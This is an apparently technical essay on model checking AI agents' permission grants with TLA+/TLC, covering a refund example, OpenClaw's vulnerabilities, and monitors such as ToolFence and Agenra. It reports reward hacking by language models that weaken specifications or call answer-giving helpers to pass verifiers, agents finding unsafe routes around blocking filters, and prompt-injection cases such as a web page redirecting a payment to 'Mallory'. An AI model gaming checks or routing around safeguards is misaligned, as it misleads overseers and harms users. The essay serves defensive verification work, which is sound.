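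Suppose the shop's engineer believes that the payment service refuses expired calls, and models it that way. A log from the real system contains these events: Request 1, Timeout 1, Request 2, Land 2, Land 1. The model accepts the first four events but has no action that lets call 1 take effect after its timeout, so TLC rejects the log. Either the engineer misunderstood the payment service or the service has a bug. In both cases, the model's earlier pass on `AtMostOne` doesn't apply to the system the shop is running.

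An article by the Specula team for SIGOPS, the ACM's operating systems group, describes a finer-grained version of the method, which cuts each log into windows containing the state before an action, the action, and the state after. TLC checks each window separately, which gives a pass rate for every action. In the shop's log, every window would pass except the one for Land 1.

An action can also have no windows. This happened with one lock operation in a test of the Asterinas operating system, because none of the recorded runs had used it. Finding no mismatches was therefore not evidence that the model was right about that operation. For a grant, rare actions such as revocations and late payments are the most likely to be missing from the logs, so the engineer should trigger them deliberately.

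A model that allows everything accepts every log, so trace validation also needs a check for behavior that the model allows but the real code does not. While modelling how the Kudu database copies data between servers, one of Specula's agents made the model match a log by letting a server always overwrite the end of its own record, which the real code does only when there is a conflict. The looser model accepted the log but also allowed a delayed message to erase an entry the servers had already committed. Specula caught the error because it checks each repaired model against the protocol's invariants as well as the logs.

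### Models that should fail

A negative model is a deliberately faulty version that the checker should reject. It tests whether the property can fail. In Wayne's example of a machine and its environment, a number was supposed to settle down, but the property's condition was never true, so the check would have passed with any conclusion. A negative model in which the number never settled down would also have passed, which would have exposed the mistake.

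OpenClaw's documentation lists 18 models that should pass and 17 that should fail. The pairs for its limit on pending requests are among them. Others cover these claims:

- Nobody can reuse an approval to run a command.
- An unauthorized person in a group chat can't use a control command to get around the rule that the agent responds only when someone mentions it.
- Private messages from different people stay in separate sessions unless the owner has linked them.
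- If a chat service delivers the same event twice, the agent processes it once.

For the shop, the original late-call design can serve as the negative model for the repaired one. TLC should run on both versions whenever someone edits the model or the property.

The engineer also has to check why the negative model fails. With its default settings, TLC stops at the harmless deadlock in the late-call model before reaching the double refund. A script that checks only for an error would count this as the expected failure, so the script should check for a violation of `AtMostOne` by name.

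A negative model shows only that the property detects one fault. OpenClaw's models also don't run automatically when its code changes, so a pair can become out of date without anyone noticing.

### Repair from counterexamples

TraceFix, released in May 2026 by Xia and colleagues, uses counterexamples to repair protocols for groups of agents. A language model reads a description of the task and lists the agents, the resources they share and the channels they can send messages on. A program checks this list for errors such as a channel to an agent that doesn't exist. The language model then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, and TLC checks for deadlocks, two agents holding the same lock, and locks or messages left over at the end. If TLC finds a violation, the language model receives the trace and edits the steps, and TLC runs again.

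Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 48 protocols mentioned earlier, of which 62.5% passed at first and the rest after at most four repairs. Most of the failures were on hard tasks:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Passed at first |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16 | 14 |
| Medium | 16 | 12 |
| Hard | 16 | 4 |

Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 dealt with deadlocks, five with checks that timed out, three with syntax errors and one with an unread message. The nine tasks that used locks but no messages all passed on the first attempt. Language models can apparently produce the standard solution for locks, in which every agent takes them in the same order.

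One of the hard tasks shows how a trace can help find a fault in an agent that is not itself stuck. Four researcher agents, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor write a survey paper together. TLC found a deadlock after 97 steps. The fault was in the analyst, which finished after answering one request from each researcher. The reviewer sent one researcher's section back for changes, and the researcher asked the analyst for new figures. The analyst never answered, so the researcher waited for the analyst, the reviewer for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer.

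The repair replaced the analyst's fixed number of requests with a record of which researchers had finished. A second repair corrected the same mistake in the reviewer, and TLC then searched 7.7 million states without finding a violation.

To see whether such repairs help when agents actually run, Xia and colleagues compared a version that failed TLC with one that passed for each of 15 tasks. Everything else stayed the same. Each version ran nine times, with zero, one or two deliberate faults such as a failed tool call:

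| | Failed TLC | Passed TLC |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 135 | 135 |
| Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock | 42 (31.1%) | 19 (14.1%) |
| Average share of objectives completed | 72.6% | 82.1% |

In a livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress. The difference was smallest in runs without deliberate faults, which makes sense because the repairs mostly affect retries and unusual orders of events. This is good evidence that the repairs help, although 15 tasks are a small sample and the nine runs of each task are not independent.

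The remaining 14.1% is consistent with TLC's result. The agents receive their verified steps in a prompt, and the surrounding software enforces the locks and channels but not the order of the steps, so an agent can leave the verified protocol and get stuck. TLC also didn't check for livelock.

TLC can find faults that short tests miss. In a task with several software developers, the version that failed TLC's check let a developer hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and let the test runner hold the build server while waiting for the repository. None of the nine runs of this version deadlocked. With two faults deliberately introduced, it completed only 70.8% of its objectives, while the repaired version completed 100%. This was probably because the reviewer left after three approvals even if a developer still needed a second review, a fault that TLC had also exposed.

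### Repairs that pass for the wrong reason

A repair can pass because it stops the system from doing anything, because it weakens the property, or because it removes the events that cause trouble. To detect this in the refund model, the engineer can add two statements that *ought* to be false:

```
NobodyPaid  == \A i \in {1, 2} : status[i] \notin {"done", "late"}
NoRetryPaid == ~(status[1] = "expired" /\ status[2] = "done")
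```

`NobodyPaid` means no refund ever takes effect (`\notin` means "is not one of"). `NoRetryPaid` means call 2 never succeeds after call 1 has expired. If the design is useful, TLC should find violations of both, and its counterexamples are runs in which the customer gets the money. Doshi and colleagues used Alloy in the same way to confirm that their calendar agent could still do its job.

Here are four changes to the original late-call design, all of which pass:

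| Change | States | What shows whether it is a real repair |
|---|---|---|
| The payment service refuses expired calls | 12 | TLC violates both statements, as it should |
| No call ever takes effect | 8 | `NobodyPaid` holds |
| The property forbids only two *done* calls | 21 | The new property also holds in the original, faulty design |
| Calls never time out | 5 | `NoRetryPaid` holds, and real logs contain timeouts |

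A reviewer can easily miss that the property has been weakened. "The two calls are never both done" seems to rule out double refunds, but it ignores calls that take effect late. The original design never has two *done* calls, so it passes TLC unchanged.

Some TraceFix repairs simplified a protocol so that TLC could finish, and these carry a similar risk. In the comparison of failed and passed versions, one task that had originally run out of time showed no difference, and another showed only a moderate difference. When Xia and colleagues reran one manufacturing task with the standard queue limit, it didn't finish within 300 seconds, so its pass probably depends on a smaller limit.

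Language models make the problem worse when their goal is to pass verification. Dolog and colleagues warn that a language model may weaken a query until it passes, so they keep the user in control of the requirements. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports such behavior during training with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Some tasks included a helper function that already gave the answer, and the model earned full marks by calling it. The verifier worked correctly, but the specification was too weak to require the intended program.

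*SpecRL* (2026) describes training a language model to write specifications. The model gets no reward for `ensures true`, which holds for any result, or `requires false`, which no call can satisfy. Without this rule, an empty specification that passes can score higher than a serious attempt that fails.

A sensible precaution is to let the repairing agent edit the design but not the properties, the negative models or the statements that should be false. TraceFix partly does this, since its repairs change the agents' steps but not the list of agents and channels. Specula lets the agent change an invariant, but only if it cites evidence from the code or its documentation that the old one was wrong.

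### How well language models write TLA+

TraceFix's agents wrote protocols from scratch. Modelling an existing system is harder because the model also has to match the code. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models do this for eleven systems. It scores each TLA+ model on whether its syntax is valid, TLC can run it, it fits logs of the real system and it satisfies a set of invariants. People supply the invariants, and a language model only adapts them to the names in each TLA+ model, so the benchmark doesn't test whether language models can work out what a system should guarantee.

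In the 2025 results, four language models all did well at modeling a 213-line spinlock, a simple kind of lock. For a 2,159-line program that keeps copies of data consistent, only one of them wrote a formal model that TLC could run well enough to compare with logs, and that formal model matched 7.7% of the logged actions.

SIGOPS reports a 2026 rerun with eleven newer language models. Most scored close to 100% on syntax, but the average score was about 46% for fitting the logs and 41% for the invariants. Gemini 3.1 had the best invariant score, at 81%. Many of the formal models that the language models wrote followed a textbook version of the protocol instead of the code. For example, in the coordination service ZooKeeper, a new vote from a server replaces its old one. Claude Sonnet's formal model kept both, which can change the result of an election. It also refused messages from a later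 election round, whereas the real server moves to the later round and then processes the message.

A textbook model of a quota checks the limit and takes a unit in a single step, so it would miss the race between concurrent requests for the last unit.

Tools and feedback improve the results a great deal. On five systems with hand-written invariants, Cheng, Su and colleagues report the following:

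| System | Language model | SysMoBench score | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus 4.8 | 81% | 2 |
| Claude Code with TLA+ tools | Opus 4.8 | 82% | 3 |
| Specula | Opus 4.8 | 100% | 62 |
| Specula | Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 10 |
| Specula | Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 0 |

The same research group built Specula and the benchmark, and Specula's agents keep revising a model until it passes the same kinds of test that the benchmark scores. Specula's perfect score is therefore less informative than the 249 bugs it found across 48 systems. The researchers reported 89 of these bugs, and developers have confirmed 68. The median cost per system was $57, and the median time was 3.7 hours. Specula had to repair its first draft of the model for all 48 systems.

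Language models do worse when they have only a plain-language description and no code to test against. *TLA+-Bench* (2026) found that every model it tested was far better at writing valid TLA+ than correct TLA+, and that correctness fell sharply on harder tasks.

*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures. At best, 26.6% of the specifications had valid syntax and 8.6% passed TLC. But these are averages over 25 open-weight language models, many of them small or old. All the passes came from one of four ways of writing the prompt, and the other three had none because of technical failures such as missing modules and conflicting directories. The study is therefore weak evidence about what current language models can do.

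None of these benchmarks covers agents' grants. TraceFix's tasks are the closest, because they start from a description and involve a few agents. But TLC checked those protocols mainly for general faults such as deadlocks, which a language model can look for in any design. A limit of one refund per order is specific to the shop, so a person has to supply it or check the language model's version.

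## What a passing check does not cover

The repaired refund design passed TLC in a model with two calls and a payment service that checks a call's status and pays in one indivisible step. The shop's host may send thousands of calls, its payment service may check and pay in separate steps, and other programs may be able to issue refunds. An engineer can show that some of these differences don't matter, but for the rest, the pass is no evidence about the real system.

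### More calls and more agents

Engineers who check small models usually assume that most faults in a design show up in some small example. Jackson, who designed Alloy, calls this the small-scope hypothesis. In support of it, Zheng and colleagues point out that recent incidents with agent protocols needed only one tool per server or a single exposed endpoint.

A check can miss a fault that appears only with one more agent than the model has. Suppose a sink compares permissions at the first handoff but not at later ones. In a model with two agents, the shop's agent delegates to the returns agent, and no agent is left to receive a second handoff, so `NoWidening` holds. With a third agent, TLC finds the run in which the courier's agent gets the refund permission. Zheng and colleagues combine protocols only in pairs, because triples would multiply the states and make it harder to see which bridge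 action caused a failure, so their models can't show a failure that requires three different protocols.

A cutoff theorem removes this doubt by showing that a property that holds at a certain size also holds at every larger size. The late-call model has a cutoff of two calls. To see why, suppose that a run with any number of calls contains two refunds, paid through calls *i* and *j*, and that we remove every step belonging to another call. The host could send *i* only when the unit was free, which means that no call was *pending* or *done*. Since *j* was neither, the unit is also free when the host sends *i* in the shortened run. The same argument applies to sending *j*, and timeouts and landings depend only on the call's own status. The shortened run is therefore legal, has two calls and still contains both refunds, so TLC would have found it in the two-call model.

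The argument holds whether or not the payment service accepts expired calls, so the 12-state pass for the repaired design covers any number of calls.

If the shop allows *q* refunds instead of one, the shortened run has to keep *q* + 1 calls, so the cutoff is *q* + 1. If the limit is ten, a model with two calls would pass even with the original fault, because two calls can't add up to eleven refunds. With eleven calls, the repaired design has 4^11 − 2^11 = 4,192,256 states, which TLC can still search. Each call is *new*, *pending*, *expired* or *done*, and the only unreachable combinations are those in which all eleven are *pending* or *done*.

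This proof assumes that other calls can only block an agent's progress. If one agent needs another to act, removing the other agent's steps breaks the run. Liveness is also harder, because the agent with ten units of quota got stuck only at its tenth lost call. Without a cutoff, the practical remedy is to rerun the check at larger sizes until it takes too long, and to attempt a proof if the property matters enough. Run times grow quickly. For Syncline, a program that synchronizes documents, *formal verification* lists run times of under a minute for two clients and one document, and 5 to 30 minutes for three clients and two documents.

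### When agents can create agents

If agents can start new agents and give them permissions, the system can grow without limit. A classic result shows how hard it then becomes to verify permissions in general. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes permissions as a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to that object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. A command can check for certain rights, and then add or delete rights, or create or destroy subjects and objects. For example, one command lets a file's owner give someone else the right to read it.

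Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system of this kind, whether any sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that lacked it.

*The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (Rothstein, 2005) outlines the proof that no algorithm can always predict whether a right will leak. The proof builds a set of permissions that imitates a Turing machine, an abstract computer with an unlimited tape. Subjects serve as the squares of the tape and rights as the symbols on it. Each command carries out one step of the machine, creating a new subject when the step requires another square. A certain right leaks exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any program halts, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

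The result does not apply to a design with a fixed set of agents, resources and rights, because its table has only finitely many possible contents. Three agents, four resources and two rights give 24 yes-or-no entries, or about 16.8 million possible tables, and a checker can go through them all. The same is true of a system whose agents start other agents if the software caps how many can exist at once.

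Some designs without a cap can also be checked, because the theorem rules out only a single method that works for all systems. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) gives an example in which alice owns a file and anybody can create new subjects. The only command that grants the right to read requires the giver to have that right already. Nobody has it at the start, so nobody can ever get it, however many subjects are created. According to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 that an algorithm can check in time proportional to the system's size.

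Harrison and colleagues also found an algorithm that decides whether a right can leak in systems where each command performs only one operation. They admitted that such systems are not very realistic. Creating a file and making its creator the owner, for example, already takes two operations. Their proof resembles a cutoff theorem because it relies on the claim that one newly created subject is enough to produce any possible leak. It also assumes that deletions never help to cause a leak, which Tripunitara and Li showed is wrong. By the 1976 definition, a right leaks whenever it enters a cell that lacked it immediately before, so deleting a right and restoring it counts as a leak. A corrected proof shows that the problem is still decidable, but the error went unreported for 30 years and several popular textbooks repeated it. An engineer who relies on a cutoff should therefore also run the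 checker at one or two sizes above it.

### A check and a payment in two steps

Suppose the real payment service looks up a call's status with one database query and sends the money with another. The model then needs two actions in place of *Land*, and a variable that records which calls have passed the check:

```
Check(i) == status[i] = "pending" /\ ~checked[i]
            /\ checked' = [checked EXCEPT ![i] = TRUE]
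            /\ UNCHANGED <<free, status>>

Apply(i) == checked[i] /\ status[i] \in {"pending", "expired"}
            /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![i] =
                 IF status[i] = "pending" THEN "done" ELSE "late"]
            /\ UNCHANGED <<free, checked>>
```

*Request* and *Timeout* stay the same, except that they leave `checked` unchanged. TLC now finds a double refund in seven steps:

| Step | Free units | Call 1 | Call 2 | Refunds paid |
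|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | new | new | 0 |
| Request 1 | 0 | pending | new | 0 |
| Check 1 | 0 | pending, checked | new | 0 |
| Timeout 1 | 1 | expired, checked | new | 0 |
| Request 2 | 0 | expired, checked | pending | 0 |
| Check 2 | 0 | expired, checked | pending, checked | 0 |
| Apply 1 | 0 | late | pending, checked | 1 |
| Apply 2 | 0 | late | done | 2 |

Both checks gave the right answer when they ran. No shorter run breaks the rule, because a call needs three steps to become *done* and four to become *late*, and the two calls still can't both be *done*. The model has 40 reachable states, and 3 of them violate `AtMostOne`.

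If the status and the payment are in the same database, a transaction can combine the two steps again. If the money moves through an outside bank, the check can instead claim the call. *Timeout* then gets the extra condition `~checked[i]`, so the host can't take back the unit once the payment service has checked the call. With this change, the model has 16 states and no violation. The design requires the timeout and the check to update the same record. If the service crashes after the check, the unit stays taken until somebody finds out whether the bank paid.

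The engineer can choose the step size by ending a step wherever the code waits, such as at a network call or a query outside a transaction. Unnecessary splits add states and may cause false alarms, but the check can miss a double payment if a needed split is left out.

The gap can also involve something the model omits. For example, a flaw in OpenClaw let it run an approved command after someone had rewritten the script that the command ran. Averlon's *CVE-2026-32978* explains that, for some script runners, the approval didn't cover the contents of the file on disk. The command's text stayed the same from approval to execution, so a model that represented the text but not the file would pass, however finely the engineer divided the steps.

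### Routes that are not in the model

Suppose the shop's finance staff can also issue refunds from a web dashboard. If the agent and a staff member both refund the same order, the customer gets $80. `AtMostOne` still holds, because the model contains only the host's calls.

It helps to start from the sink and list everything that can reach it, including every credential it accepts. For the shop, that is everything that can make the payment service pay. Preferably, the payment service itself enforces the limit of one refund per order, whichever route a request takes. If the engineer can't rule out a route, the model can include an action that lets anything happen through it. Any property that then fails depends on that route being closed, so a firewall or a runtime monitor has to keep it closed.

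Some routes around a permission are inside the product. OpenClaw has a separate permission for approving commands. NVD's *CVE-2026-28473* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a way around it in versions before 2026.2.2. A client without that permission could send `/approve` as a chat message, and the chat system passed the approval on through its own privileged connection. The command then had the live approval that the rules required, but the approval came from a client that had no right to give it.

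A person can also be a route around an agent's permissions. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes an add-on that was presented as a source of stock prices. Its instructions listed a helper program as a requirement, the agent passed this on, and a user who followed the advice installed malware. OpenClaw's rules for commands didn't apply because the user, not the agent, ran the program.

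One channel in a model may also represent many in the code. OpenClaw connects to 15 messaging platforms, and Suwansathit and colleagues found that each connection had its own code for deciding who may write to the agent. A passing check on the modelled channel covers all 15 only if their code applies the same rule. Using one shared function for that decision would ensure this and leave less code to check.

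Routes that a check leaves out matter more for agents than for most software because an agent that meets a refusal may look for another way. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in July 2026, AI agents under evaluation reached outside systems through flaws in shared infrastructure. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites an experiment with agents that carry out transactions, in which a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study and, according to the survey, needs replication.

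### Empty and wrong properties

An invariant can hold simply because the model's actions can never occur. Suppose an engineer writes the delegation model and forgets to give the shop's agent any initial permissions. *Delegate* requires a nonempty set of permissions that the giver has, so no agent can delegate. With deadlock detection off, TLC examines one state and reports that `NoWidening` holds.

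The engineer can detect this from the number of states, and TLC can also report how often each action occurred. A fault is harder to see when other parts of the model are active and only the property's condition is never true. The engineer can then check a statement that should be false, as with `NobodyPaid`. In the delegation model, "no agent ever has a giver" should fail after one step. If it passes, any rule about givers would pass too.

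A property can also be about the wrong thing. OpenClaw compared each sender with a list of permitted people. On Nextcloud Talk, it accepted a match on either the account's permanent ID or its display name, which users can change. If the list contained "alice", anyone could rename themselves "alice" and get through. A model with a single variable for the sender does not distinguish the ID from the name, so the property "only listed senders get through" passes despite this flaw.

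Ordinary tests also missed this fault. One test for Telegram confirmed that OpenClaw accepted a listed username, which the developers treated as a feature. When they fixed the fault, they kept the test but reversed its expected result. Suwansathit and colleagues count 13 advisories with this cause across OpenClaw's messaging platforms. To catch such a fault in a model, the engineer has to ask who can change each value that a rule depends on. Here the model needs a variable for the name and an action that lets the attacker change it. The checker then returns a two-step run in which the attacker changes the name and sends a message.

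Using a language model to translate requirements into formal rules adds another source of error. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language had the right meaning. Planning tasks differ from access rules, so these numbers are a poor guide to the error rate for permission rules. Whatever the rate, a checker can't detect a mistranslation, because it checks the design against the translated rule, not the original requirement.

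### Harm within the grant

The agent can do damage even if all the rules are correct. The shop's agent may refund less than $50 without approval, once per order. If a fraudster persuades it by email to refund 300 orders at $49 each, the shop loses $14,700 and no invariant fails. Suwansathit and colleagues make the same point about policy engines, which receive an ordinary tool call without information about the intent behind it.

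A checker can't determine whether a refund is deserved, but it can find the most money an agent could lose the shop in a day. The engineer adds a variable for the money paid out that day and an invariant that it never exceeds some amount, then raises the amount until the check passes. This maximum is $200 with the daily limit mentioned earlier, but grows with the number of orders if there is no limit. The shop can then decide whether it could bear that loss every day until somebody noticed.

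### OpenClaw's models and its vulnerabilities

OpenClaw is a widely used product with these gaps. On January 26 and 27, 2026, the project first published the claims it had checked with TLC. Its documentation says that the models are not the full implementation and may drift from it, that the results cover only the states TLC explores, and that some claims assume correct deployment and configuration.

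Suwansathit and colleagues count 470 security advisories for OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, and *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counts 602 by May 15. Of the 470, 84 concern parts of the product that none of the published claims cover, mainly the containers that isolate tools (39), add-ons (28) and the text that the language model reads (11). The other 386 concern the gateway, the messaging channels, the rules for commands and the dispatch of tool calls. OpenClaw has claims about some of these parts, but a claim about one gateway rule doesn't cover the whole gateway.

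Several flaws did fall within the modelled paths. OpenClaw claims that running a command on a connected machine requires a permitted command and, if the owner has turned approvals on, a live approval that nobody can reuse. The code broke this in three ways:

- OSV's *CVE-2026-28466* (2026) describes a gateway that failed to remove internal approval fields from a client's request. A client with a valid login could fill them in and skip the approval.
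- In NVD's *CVE-2026-26325 Detail*, a request contained the command in two forms. OpenClaw could check one and run the other.
- In NVD's *CVE-2026-32058 Detail* (2026), someone with an approval's ID could reuse it with different environment variables, which are settings that can change what a command does.

Two more flaws concern the rules for strangers who write to the agent. One is the wrongly scoped cap on pending requests. The other, described in GitLab's *GHSA-vjp8-wprm-2jw9* (2026), is that approving a sender on one account could also admit them on another.

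Some flaws were outside every claim. NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026) describes how OpenClaw took an address from a link, connected to it without asking, and sent it a token. OpenClaw's claim about the gateway covers who can connect to it from outside, not outgoing connections. The race between simultaneous login attempts was also outside every claim, because OpenClaw's model of that kind of race covers only pending requests.

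| Flaw | Fixed in version | Within a modelled path? | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token sent to an address from a link | 2026.1.29 | No | No claim about outgoing connections |
| `/approve` sent as a chat message | 2026.2.2 | Partly | The claim requires an approval but doesn't say from whom |
| Client fills in the approval fields | 2026.2.14 | Yes | The code doesn't enforce the rule |
| One form of a command checked, another run | 2026.2.14 | Yes | The claim mentions only one command |
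| Approval reused with new settings | 2026.2.26 | Yes | The claim doesn't mention the settings |
| Approval carries over to another account | 2026.2.26 | Yes | The claim doesn't mention accounts |
| Cap applied to the whole channel | 2026.3.31 | Yes | The claim has the wrong scope |
| Login attempts race past a limit | 2026.4.4 | No | No claim about logins |

The last column is based on the wording of the claims because the models are no longer public. Finding these flaws doesn't seem to require a larger model. They involve missing variables and routes, a property with the wrong scope, or code that doesn't follow the rule. This small selection suggests that an engineer with limited time should compare the model with the code before adding a third agent. The list is also one-sided, because OpenClaw's advisories would not include faults that the models helped its developers avoid.

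Suwansathit and colleagues describe an option in the connection to Twilio, a phone and messaging service, that turned off the check on where messages came from. The documentation called the option "less secure". A claim that assumes correct configuration doesn't apply to a system whose owner turned the option on.

The cap on pending requests is probably a case of real drift, where the code and its requirements changed after the model passed. GitLab's *Advisories for Nuget/Openclaw package* (2026) reports that approvals carried over between accounts in versions before 2026.2.26. NVD's *CVE-2026-41346 Detail* (2026) lists the cap as a flaw starting with that version. Apparently the release separated approvals by account but still applied the cap to the whole channel. The claim that the cap is "for a channel" may have been reasonable in January and become wrong a month later.

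OpenClaw also changed its claim about private messages. In January, it said that conversations with different people stay separate by default. It now says that all of an owner's private messages share one session by default, and it expects owners of inboxes with several users to turn on separation. Either the default changed or the first claim was wrong, and the model could have passed its check in both cases.

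Running TLC automatically after every code change would not have caught any of this, because the model is a separate file and gives the same result until someone edits it. The automatic run also has to compare the model with fresh logs from the software. If that is too much work, the project can at least record which version of the code each model describes and require a review of the model whenever that code changes.

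## Comparison with testing and runtime monitoring

Comparing a model with fresh logs is partly testing, because somebody has to run the real software to get the logs. And a payment service that refuses expired refunds is a small runtime monitor, since it examines each call as it arrives and blocks those that break a rule. The three methods overlap in practice, but they leave different faults behind:

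| | Model checking | Testing | Runtime monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Every run of a model, within its bounds | Some runs of the real software | The current run of the real software |
| When it acts | At any time, even before there is code | Once there is code, usually before release | Before each action, while the system is in use |
| What it can miss | Anything the model leaves out | Orders and inputs that no test run included | Actions that bypass it, and harm that its rules allow |
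| Main cost | Writing the model and keeping it current | Enough runs, with language-model calls if the agent is real | A delay on each call, and legitimate actions that it blocks |

### The odds of missing a rare order

In a design like OpenClaw's, two requests can race for the last pending place. Suppose two strangers each write to the agent at a random moment within the same 20 seconds, and the server takes one millisecond between reading the count of pending requests and changing it. Both requests get through only if they arrive within a millisecond of each other, which has a probability of about 2 × 0.001/20, or one in 10,000.

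If test runs are independent, the chance that 1,000 of them all miss the race is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905,

or about 90%. A tester would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the race once. At ten cents of language-model calls per run, that would cost $3,000.

Assuming that test runs are independent also overstates the chance of finding the race, because a test suite on one fast machine tends to repeat the same timing and may never trigger it. If 1,000 such pairs of messages arrive each day once the software is in use, the race will occur about once every ten days.

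### Tests that control the schedule

A tester can control the order of steps with a schedule-controlled simulation, which runs the real code but replaces the clock, the network and the scheduler with a test program. Whenever several steps could come next, the test program picks one and records its choice. It can also trigger a thirty-second timeout without waiting thirty seconds.

The race for the last place occurs when, after the first request passes its check, the simulator runs the second request's check before the first request's write. If it chooses between these two steps with equal probability, half of all runs contain the race, and the chance of missing it in ten runs is one in 1,024.

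A random run is less likely to produce the seven-step double refund, in which the payment service checks and pays separately. Suppose the agent always retries and the simulator picks evenly among the possible steps. Call 1's check has to come before its timeout, the timeout before the payment, and call 2's check before its own timeout. Each of these orderings has an even chance, so one run in eight ends in a double refund. About one in 800 batches of fifty runs would miss it entirely.

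The recorded choices also let the tester repeat a failing run exactly, which is hard with an ordinary race. Loom, which Khan used on the budget library, works similarly.

But a simulator covers only the events programmed into it. If the simulated payment service never pays late, the tests will miss the late refund, just as a model without that action would. Random testing also becomes inefficient at finding faults that depend on many specific choices. A fault that requires one particular choice out of two at each of 20 points comes up about once in a million runs, while a model checker explores each state only once. The simulator also can't control a hosted language model, so the agent's requests have to come from a script, a recording or a random generator.

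### What tests include and models omit

A model with a single variable for a command can't represent the OpenClaw flaw in which the program checked one form of a command and ran another. A test that sends two different forms to the real program exposes the flaw, and testing with random inputs may find it even if nobody suspected it.

Tests can also measure how a language model behaves. In *Agenra*, by Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), two agents handled a private report while exposed to hidden instructions to send it out. Without a guard, the agent running Qwen made an unauthorized send in 15 of 20 runs, and the one running Hermes in one of 20. A formal model that lets the agent request anything treats the two alike. That suits checking whether the rules are sound, but a company choosing between language models would want to know the difference.

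### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only halt the program just before a forbidden step. Such a monitor must base its decision on the steps so far. Any sequence of steps it allows must therefore be acceptable even if the program stops there. A run that breaks the rule must also do so after finitely many steps, because otherwise there would be no point at which to halt it. Rules that meet both conditions and judge each run by itself are safety properties, so a monitor that can only halt the program can't enforce liveness.

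In Schneider's example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has been paid from doing anything except provide the service, but it can't make the seller provide it. Similarly, a monitor in the refund system can block every unapproved refund, but it can't ensure that every approved refund is paid.

Some safety properties are out of reach too. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for a resource" is a safety property, because a finite run can show a violation. But a monitor would have to stop time to prevent one. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), deal with this by separating events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a clock tick. Roughly, a rule is enforceable if every violation happens at an event the monitor can prevent. Two of their examples look alike but come out differently:

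- *After a failure, no login for 3 time units.* A monitor can enforce this by refusing logins until enough ticks have passed.
- *After a request, a delivery within 3 time units.* A monitor can't enforce this, because the violation happens at a tick.

A monitor can refuse a call after a lease has ended, but it can't guarantee that a revocation reaches every server within a minute. The design has to guarantee that, and a model checker that supports clocks, such as UPPAAL, can check whether it does.

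These limits are looser for monitors that can do more than halt. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proves that a monitor that can hold actions and release them later can enforce every reasonable safety property and some liveness properties. Suppose the shop wants an accounting entry for every refund, and the agent pays first and makes the entry second. A monitor that can only halt must either forbid the payment or risk that the entry is never made. A stronger monitor can hold the payment until the agent requests the entry, then release both. This works only if the agent can continue without the result of the payment and both calls succeed once released.

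Rules about leaks are also hard to monitor, because whether a message reveals a secret can depend on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only one run. Real monitors therefore enforce a stricter rule that is easier to check. One of Schneider's examples forbids every message after the program has read a file, which prevents the leak but also blocks harmless messages.

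Blocking more actions never violates a safety property, so a monitor that blocks everything is safe but useless. An evaluation that reports how many attacks were blocked should also report how many tasks were completed or actions permitted.

### How FAVA, ToolFence and Agenra decide

Three designs from 2026 put a monitor between the agent and its tools. They differ most in where the rules come from.

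*FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn the task description and the agent's earlier tool calls into a structured list of data, actions, prerequisites and destinations. An ordinary program then builds a graph in which labels such as "secret" follow the data unless a trusted function, such as one that redacts text, removes them. Before each action that has an effect, Z3 checks whether the action would send data with a protected label to a forbidden destination. If so, FAVA blocks the action and reports the path the data took. FAVA also blocks an action when Z3 finds no violation but the language model has marked the task as sensitive or ambiguous.

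The graph can also represent rules about the order of events, for example that the tests must pass before the agent commits code. Zhang and colleagues examined projects' instruction files for coding agents and found such rules in 90% of the projects.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) has a language model write the permissions for each task before the agent reads anything from outside. Each permission specifies one tool, the allowed source of every sensitive argument, and the number of uses allowed. The monitor keeps the permissions as tokens in a Petri net, a model in which a step can happen only when the tokens it needs are in place.

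If the user asks the agent to pay BillPay $100 and a web page contains an instruction to pay Mallory $100 instead, the monitor blocks the payment to Mallory because the token is for BillPay, even though the tool and the amount are the same. Text from a tool can supply a value that the user asked for, but it can never create a token. If the agent needs a permission that isn't on the list, a separate language model decides whether to grant it.

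ToolFence checks a call and reserves one use in an indivisible step. It releases the use only after confirming that the call had no effect, and keeps it reserved if the outcome is unknown. This avoids the mistake in the late-call design, where the host released the use after a timeout.

In Agenra, the application's developers write the policy themselves, and a core written in Lean enforces it. In the main example, the agent has to extract the public fields of a private report, look up Alice's address and send her the result once. The agent refers to stored values by identifiers, so it can't present the private report as the public summary. The core checks where the text came from, how confidential it is, whether the recipient matches the directory, and whether the user's and the application's quotas each have a use left. It deducts a use from each quota before the tool runs and doesn't restore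 it if the tool fails.

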